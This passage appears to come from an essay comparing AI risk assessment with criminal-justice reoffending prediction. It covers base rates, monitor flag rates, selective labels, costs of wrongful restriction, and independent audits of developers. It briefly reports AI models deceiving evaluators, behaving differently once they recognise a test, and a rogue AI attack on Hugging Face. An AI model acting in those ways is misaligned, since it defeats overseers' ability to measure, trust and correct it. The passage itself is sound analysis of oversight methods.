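Testers can measure a model's ability very precisely and still misjudge the harm from malicious users by a factor of ten, because their estimate of how many such users there are may be wrong. For example, if a model has 100 million users, one in a million wants to carry out a serious attack, and safeguards stop 95% of those who try, five will get through. If the share with bad intentions is really one in 100,000, 50 will get through.

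*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to turn results on test tasks into probabilities of AI-assisted cybercrime. Part of the method uses a language model as the forecaster. The model receives instructions stating that it has been overconfident in the past and that events it rates at 20% should happen two times in ten. These instructions define calibration well, but they don't make the model calibrated. By following thousands of men, researchers discovered that Static-99 overpredicted reoffending. There are far too few serious AI-assisted attacks with known details to check the model's forecasts in the same way.

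Forecasts about common behaviour are easier to check. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the last reply, and counted the unsafe replies to estimate how often it would give them after release. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate is imperfect because users' requests change over time, the same weakness that makes old reoffending tables unreliable. But a developer can compare the estimate with real conversations within days of a release, while a parole board may wait years to learn whether its predictions were right.

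The base-rate problem also arises when a developer monitors a model for rare misbehaviour. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one task in 1,600. Suppose that is the true rate of serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless tasks. Out of 1.6 million tasks, 1,000 would involve serious misbehaviour. The monitor would flag 900 of those and about 16,000 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct, even though its likelihood ratio of 90 is far higher than that of any instrument courts use. Wrong flags usually have much milder consequences here than they do for people, though, because a second check might take seconds and a paused task can often resume.

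Finally, when safeguards are in place, nobody can observe what a model would have done without them, which is a version of the selective labels problem. If OpenAI restricts Astra and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the restrictions worked or were unnecessary. AISI can switch the safeguards off in a simulation, which gives it more information than a court has about the people it detains. But a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently outside it.

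### What counts as a mistake, and who pays for it?

A "false positive" can mean an AI model wrongly judged capable of helping with a devastating attack, or a model judged dangerous that would not have led to one. Suppose a developer restricts 12 models for having this capability, and all 12 do have it, but only one would have led to an attack. There are no false positives in the first sense, but there are 11 in the second, which is the standard that courts apply to defendants.

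Developers can justify restricting the 11 more easily than a court could justify jailing 11 harmless people. A defendant loses his liberty, and perhaps his job and home, because of something he may never do. Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have interests at all, let alone a claim to liberty comparable to a person's. If restrictions turned out to harm models' interests, developers would need stronger evidence before imposing them.

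Restricting a model can harm the people who use it. A security team that can't get help finding a flaw may leave it open to attackers, and a biologist who is refused help may lose weeks of work. These harms are spread over many people, so each person usually loses much less than a jailed defendant does. The harms are also easy to overlook, because nobody records the research that a filter prevented.

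A developer can often undo a mistaken restriction. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the model's behaviour, reuse the same base model, and train later versions with rewards for acting correctly. A parole board cannot retrain a prisoner's character and repeat the same tests a few weeks later.

A mistaken release is harder to undo. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but this doesn't repair the damage already done. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can keep copies that the developer can't recall.

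### Who checks the developer?

Studies of a risk assessment instrument tend to report better results when its designers conduct them than when independent researchers do. There is too little evidence on AI to measure a similar effect, but the disagreement over Astra shows why outside tests are needed. OpenAI's headline claim was that Astra was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI included AISI's less favorable results in its system card, but Socket notes that it left them out of the launch announcement.

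Changing tests can also make a developer's progress hard to judge. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, because its tests and grading methods change. Singh and Castillo describe a similar problem in prisons. If a prison switches to an instrument that gives less weight to changeable facts, a prisoner's next score may not reflect his progress. A developer can fix this simply by running the old model on the new test. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra when it updated some of its alignment evaluations in September.

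Outside investigators still depend on the company's cooperation. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

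METR's report is more credible because METR was open about these conditions, but people would rightly be suspicious of a prison service that chose its own auditor and edited the result. The headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI had still not disclosed some facts.

METR has since called for independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, including whether a particular round of training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would stop it. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, so investigators could still be working on one model when its successor is released.
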